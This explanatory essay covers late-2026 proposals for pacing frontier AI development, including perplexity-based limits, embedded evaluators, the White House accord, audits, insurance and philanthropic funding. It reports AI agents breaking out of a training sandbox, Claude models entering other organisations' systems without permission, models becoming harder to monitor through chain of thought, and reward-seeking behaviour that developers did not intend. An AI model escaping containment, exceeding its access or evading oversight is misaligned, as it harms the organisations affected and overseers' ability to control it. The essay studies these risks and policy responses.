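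Amodei had earlier called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. In September he said he had changed his position because of the incident and because of how quickly AI had been advancing since roughly the summer, as it took over more of the work of building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

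That forecast is a guess about future abilities. The incident is much better evidence that developers can't yet rely on their agents to stay within bounds. Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

He also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it means waiting to slow down until models are dangerous enough to be worth studying, which leaves less room for error.

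### The proposals of autumn 2026

State legislators made the first of the autumn's proposals on 3 September, when five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published a letter on the New York State Assembly's website. They asked the frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, negotiate its terms jointly and let third parties verify it. They left the limits and the method of measurement to the companies. They still wanted laws, but they appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

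Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki said this was becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing anything down.

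He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, meaning standards a developer must meet before it continues. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. But he also wrote that OpenAI was concentrating its research on recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He didn't think greatly accelerating research was the right choice for the field as a whole, so he was describing a prisoner's dilemma.

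Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic committed to take regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said companies could take the steps out of order, but verifying any promise about pace would depend on the evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

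In November, Amodei turned his plan into an outline for a US law. Its five principles are risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of frontier development, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give the company's staff and evaluators time to study the new model and look for hidden flaws before it starts shaping its successor.

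Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

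Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In his commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, because a company can't break a limit until someone sets a number for it. The proposal did at least suggest a unit for the limit.

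### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

That unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)]

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

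Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Their perplexity has therefore fallen from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

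In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that companies should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He argues that perplexity tracks general progress even when nobody knows what will come next, while an ordinary test detects only abilities that somebody thought to test for. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, companies would promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

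Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A rule based on computing power alone can therefore miss some of the most capable systems.

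It is much less clear where a limit should go. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit of 0.7 would therefore be a guess about when the danger starts.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the first scores 1.0 per token and the second 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Companies could mostly fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same unseen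 text.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that companies train models in two stages, and loss measures only one of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. The second stage can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability:

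| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan. He sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have done little to slow OpenAI in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit would have more effect now.

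Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, he argued that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to get them that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

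Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies that had reached the limit would presumably put more effort into everything it didn't cover. Still, even a one-third cut would slow progress far more than any voluntary measure has so far.

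Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants companies to track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate most closely to the danger both men describe, but they are harder to measure and a company could game them too. A combination therefore seems better than either man's preferred measure alone.

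### Competition law

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. US antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products closely resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

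Companies can reduce the legal risk by sharing test methods and safety research without agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually. That is legally safer than a contract, although a court can sometimes infer an agreement from parallel behaviour and private talks. The simplest solution is a law that sets the pace for all companies, because they would then not need an agreement. Congress could also exempt specified safety agreements. Both options depend on the government, which the state legislators expected to be too slow.

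### Chinese developers

A joint slowdown by American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors. To address this, Amodei proposes keeping export controls on advanced chips, slowing down only as far as the lead they protect allows, and seeking coordination with China on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

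In the race model, a larger lead allows more safety. But the level of safety also depends on enmity, and export controls may increase both the lead and enmity. They make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion. The lead may also be small, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the frontier in July. If American companies are only a few months ahead, a 90-day wait for each major model could quickly use up their lead.

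They would have more time if China slowed down too. The White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could help both governments respond to an accident, but neither could use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a stronger model.

### Verification

An evaluator can check a perplexity score fairly easily by running the raw model on text the company has never seen. It is much harder to establish that the company has no second, undeclared model, or that it isn't using a new model for research before a waiting period ends, and doing so would take embedded evaluators.

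Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent without the force of law. He argues that evaluators who are paid well by AI companies or their investors may be reluctant to offend them, while those who earn a fraction of what the engineers around them do will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He thinks evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on its client Enron.

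His criticism matters for the payoffs above, where verification helped only because it had a good chance of catching cheats. A company that can dismiss its evaluators can lower that chance whenever it likes. Voluntary access may still be a useful trial, because it gives legislators evidence, before they write a law, of what evaluators need.

### Regulatory capture and who sets the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). On this view, rules written with the help of today's leading companies will protect them from newcomers. A large company can afford audits and legal staff more easily than a start-up can, and a limit on frontier development could keep the current leaders ahead.

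It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture, but parts of Amodei's proposal are odd coming from a company trying to protect itself. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. Limits that apply only to the most capable models would also spare most start-ups. Whether a bill amounts to capture will depend on details like who pays for audits, which companies it covers, and whether regulators can change its thresholds without the companies' consent.

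Karpf makes a similar criticism, but Sacks used it against a plan for more regulation, while Karpf wants the government to regulate more aggressively and the industry to have less say. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that every part of his September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. That was a fair criticism of the coordination among companies in the September plan, but it has been harder to defend since November, when Amodei called for a law that would bind Anthropic too.

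Karpf's main question is still unanswered. The companies know most about their models, so a government that ignored them would probably choose bad measurements. But how much risk to accept for, say, faster medical research is not a technical question, and the people who would bear the risk have a better claim to decide it than the people who sell the product. Altman and Brockman concede part of this when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Companies and outside scientists could propose the measurements, and legislators or a public agency could set the limits.

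### What has actually slowed

Two companies have reported slowing down. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox (a closed test environment). According to Constantin, the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

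Both delays were temporary, and neither company made its delay conditional on the other's. OpenAI was also responding to a security failure it would have had to fix anyway. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so it increases by about 30 per cent in six weeks. Anthropic gave up at most roughly that much growth, and probably less, since its researchers could continue to improve their algorithms during the delay.

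The industry shows no sign of slowing. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's figures that progress is accelerating, with a large improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further improvement in the company's next internal model. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, but they have not announced a common limit on capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published their models' losses, but on different data and in different units, so they don't yet have a shared measure for setting a joint limit.

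## Voluntary commitments, outside auditors and insurance

Seventeen days after Amodei published his three-step plan, he and leaders of five other companies signed a much less demanding document at the White House. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Breaking such a promise can still harm a company, but usually only if outsiders find out.

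### How a promise without legal force can bind

A company that breaks a promise may lose recruits, customers and the goodwill of officials. The risk is greatest when the promise is specific and the breach is easy to see. If several companies make the same promise, reporters can also compare them and name the one that has done least. That pressure disappears if they all fall short by about the same amount.

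Customers can make a promise legally binding by writing it into a contract. Many software companies already pay for outside security audits because corporate buyers ask to see the results. In 2025, the start-up AIUC released a similar framework for AI safety audits, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). But buyers mostly want to protect themselves. A bank will pay to keep an AI agent from leaking its records, and has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

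Consumer-protection law can punish a company for a false promise, even a voluntary one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2011 by accepting an FTC order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first offence usually leads to an order without a fine.

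The FTC would find it difficult to prove that a company's safety controls weren't "robust", because the word has no agreed meaning. It could much more easily disprove a claim that an outside auditor had tested a particular model. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the government's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so the official who would bring a case against the companies is in the awkward position of also negotiating with them.

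Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its risks, but a company can protect itself by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After that warning, an investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger.

Companies may also keep a promise to avoid a law they would like less. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The threat of a law works only if companies believe it, and Trump has given them little reason to. He has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). His task force later took a harder tone, telling the companies in October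 to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

A voluntary agreement can also weaken the case for a law. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". If legislators agree with Sacks, signing the accord will have reduced the pressure on the companies.

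### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Amodei, Brockman and Zuckerberg signed for their companies, as did Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, are not among the six companies.

The one-page text, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes four layers of controls and audits but sets no dates. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of it. The companies agreed on some dates when they met the task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

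| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
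| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, if possible |

The promise about boards is the weakest. Each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

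The companies already had some of these controls, as Deutscher points out, and the controls had failed, as in the Hugging Face attack. Mascellino adds that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The outside auditor is therefore probably the most useful new element, because a company that thinks its controls work may not test them hard enough.

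But the accord gives companies most of the control over their own audits. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings and face no stated penalty for breaking the agreement. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor who checks only whether controls work "as intended" could honestly approve weak ones.

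Nobody in the four layers has explicit power to stop a release. The board committee has to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company could release a model first and fix the problems later. The earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments were stricter on this point. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

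### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing safety information and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording taken directly from the text. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

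The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67 per cent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that joined two months later. That gap may partly reflect how well the commitments suited each business. Some of the later signatories did not mainly develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights had little relevance to them.

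| Part of the commitments | Companies with evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test models for all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

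Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with 11 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can be at most 21 per cent. Companies averaged 34 per cent on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, although eight scored zero.

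These scores measure what companies have shown in public, which may differ from what they have done. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The scoring was also lenient in places. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because of a partnership with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. They also can't say how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments. As a remedy, they suggest that companies publish a report, six months after making a promise, on what they did for each part and what they changed because of it. The accord does not require such a report.

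The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies that signed had not published one, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other 12 had kept this commitment, at least formally.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) then graded those 12 documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. They found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 per cent, three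 times the median.

Anthropic scored 80 per cent in one study and 34 in the other because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had kept its promises, so a company could do well by promising little. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether those promises would meet the standards of an industry with decades of experience in preventing disasters.

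### What published ratings can do

Scores like these are also a way to steer companies. The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its planning against existential danger. Reporters can easily write about a low grade, and job candidates can ask awkward questions about it in interviews.

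There is some evidence from a related field that this works. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kogen examined Ranking Digital Rights, whose index has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. After reviewing internal documents and interviewing people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. The index's influence therefore depended partly on campaigners who were ready to act on it.

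Ratings also change what companies publish. If a rater counts only public documents, the easiest way for a company to improve its grade is to publish more of them. Some of these documents are useful, because a published promise is easier to enforce. But a rater who can't see inside a company can't tell whether a well-described safety programme is also well run.

### Auditors who depend on the company

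*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies have outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks. By the time it appeared, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had pledged to commission such reviews. An auditor can examine records that no rater sees, but depends on the company for access and usually for payment.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met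 the pollution limit. The factories they audited also reduced their emissions.

AI companies could copy this method by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. The effect might be smaller, because an AI auditor often has to decide what to measure, while a pollution auditor compares a number with a legal limit. Far fewer people can assess a frontier model than can audit pollution, and Barkett and colleagues point out that this expertise builds up mostly inside the companies that develop the models.

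Barkett and colleagues describe what can happen when an overseer relies on the company's own experts. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), acting as the agency's representatives. When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the agency had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. An AI auditor who works with the same company for years could make the same mistake without being bribed or threatened.

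### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

A conventional auditor may visit for a few weeks and read what the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator, with access much like an employee's, could follow a training run day to day, talk to the engineers and notice when the final report leaves out a problem.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the kind of access these evaluators have, but a supervisor's legal position is very different.

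| | US bank supervisor | Listed company's financial auditor | Voluntary embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does access come from? | The law | The law and a contract | The company's permission |
| Who pays? | The supervising agency | The company, through its board's audit committee | Whoever the parties agree on |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | No | Yes, but it must announce the change and hire another auditor | Yes, unless it has promised otherwise |
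| What can this person do about a serious problem? | Have the agency order the bank to change | Refuse to approve the accounts | Warn the company, and others if the agreement allows it |

Supervisors with legal powers can fail too. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but did not force it to fix them in time. An evaluator without such powers will have to be even more willing to confront the company, and will be easier to ignore.

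Since September, Anthropic has offered embedded evaluators continuing access, which goes beyond the accord's requirement that an outside evaluator have enough access to assess the controls. But Anthropic chose to grant this access and can narrow it. For example, it could leave evaluators out of a sensitive meeting or delay giving them a new model without openly breaking its promise. If evaluators agreed to keep what they see confidential, the public might never hear of a dispute over access.

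The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR. OpenAI disputes this, but his claim will worry staff at other companies as well. Evaluators who hope for a job at the company they evaluate may also soften their criticism, as Karpf warned.

Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, funding from another source and the freedom to publish their own findings. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the airlines and the FAA and publishes its conclusions in full. Only a law could guarantee evaluators access over a company's objection.

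A company could still do part of this voluntarily. It could sign a fixed-term contract with evaluators, promise to announce any early termination, state in advance which systems they may see, and let them publish their findings after removing security secrets. It could also agree not to hire them for two years afterwards. None of these steps would slow research much, so a company that refuses them should have to explain why.

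### How insurance could price risk

An insurer has its own reason to find out how dangerous a product is, because it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and will charge somewhat more than that. If better controls halve the chance, the insurer can cut the premium by about $500,000, so the developer saves money if the controls cost less than that each year. The developer can still refuse them and pay the higher premium.

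Insurers have improved safety this way before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured at a time when explosions were common. AIUC is trying something similar with AI agents by combining insurance with audits against its own standard. Other insurers offer narrower products. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

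Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one that would exclude almost any use of AI from some policies. These exclusions leave some businesses without protection, but they could also help insurers price AI risk properly, because careful and careless users pay the same when a general policy covers AI without mentioning it.

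Frontier developers can buy very little insurance compared with the damage they might do. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. According to Basu, OpenAI was recently seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so even the higher figure is about 0.02 per cent of that valuation. A policy that small gives the insurer little reason to study dangers that could cost billions.

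### Why rare catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurance works best when many customers face separate risks. If 1,000 businesses each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer will usually receive about 10 claims and almost never more than 25. If they all rely on the same AI model and can only be hit by a failure that affects all of them at once, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 1,000 in one year out of a hundred. The average is still 10 a year, but the insurer now needs enough money to pay 1,000 claims at any time. Holding that much capital is expensive, and customers pay for it through higher premiums.

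The insurer also has to estimate how likely the disaster is. Car insurers can base their estimates on millions of past accidents, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to use. If the chance of a $100 billion disaster is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, the expected annual loss is between $10 million and $1 billion. Few buyers will accept a premium based on the higher figure, but an insurer that charges much less may go bankrupt.

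Insurers can price the risk of a failed customer-service agent fairly well, and perhaps that of a large cyberattack, but not that of human extinction. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to insure against damage beyond that point. And if AI killed most of humanity, there would be no court to award compensation and no insurer to pay it.

The US dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to buy a set amount of private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. The shared pool gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors, and the same incentive would also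 be useful among AI companies. But the act also caps the operators' liability, which protects them from the full cost of the worst accidents.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for risks too large to insure. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it could have caused. If an accident did $100 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the extra award would be $1 billion. Developers would then have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and insurers would charge them for that risk.

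This depends on smaller accidents coming first and on a court being able to estimate what might have happened. Some US states also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so premiums there wouldn't reflect the risk. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm, which is the ratio in this example.

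## Philanthropic funding of AI research and policy

Philanthropists fund many of the groups that test, rate and criticise AI developers. Their grants can free evaluators from relying on the companies for money. They also fund university research, training courses and think tanks. Companies and legislators can ignore the people they fund, so grants influence AI indirectly and often take years to have an effect.

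### From a grant to an export rule

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Few people in Washington worked full time on AI policy then, so CSET began by hiring people to do so. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the US intelligence services.

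In 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep China reliant on imported chips by jointly restricting sales of chipmaking machines. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on a commission that Congress had created to advise it on AI, and in March 2021 the commission recommended similar restrictions.

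After Joe Biden became president, Matheny, Khan and their CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra took White House jobs dealing with technology and security. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, whose chief executive wants the United States to keep its chip controls.

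The grant may deserve only part of the credit. President Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. CSET probably supplied detail and trained staff for a policy that officials were already moving towards. It is also uncertain whether the policy made AI safer, since it may have increased hostility between the United States and China.

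### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Other donors provided over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Coefficient Giving is now spending very quickly. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its staff think AI may transform the world within a few years, and they want organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Staff approved $10 million for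 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first talking to him, to help him start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed helps new groups hire, but it leaves less time to find reasons to reject a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Advisers estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, software turns the estimates into proposed grants, and Tallinn makes the final decision. The fund's yearly totals have varied a lot, from about $42 million in 2023 to $24 million in 2024, according to the rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These totals understate Tallinn's giving, since he reported $51 million in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. The latest completed total is in *Further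 Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), and the fund's 2026 announcement includes an estimate for the current round.

The Future of Life Institute makes grants and runs campaigns. Much of its wealth came from one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations coordinate on AI policy and develop campaign messages.

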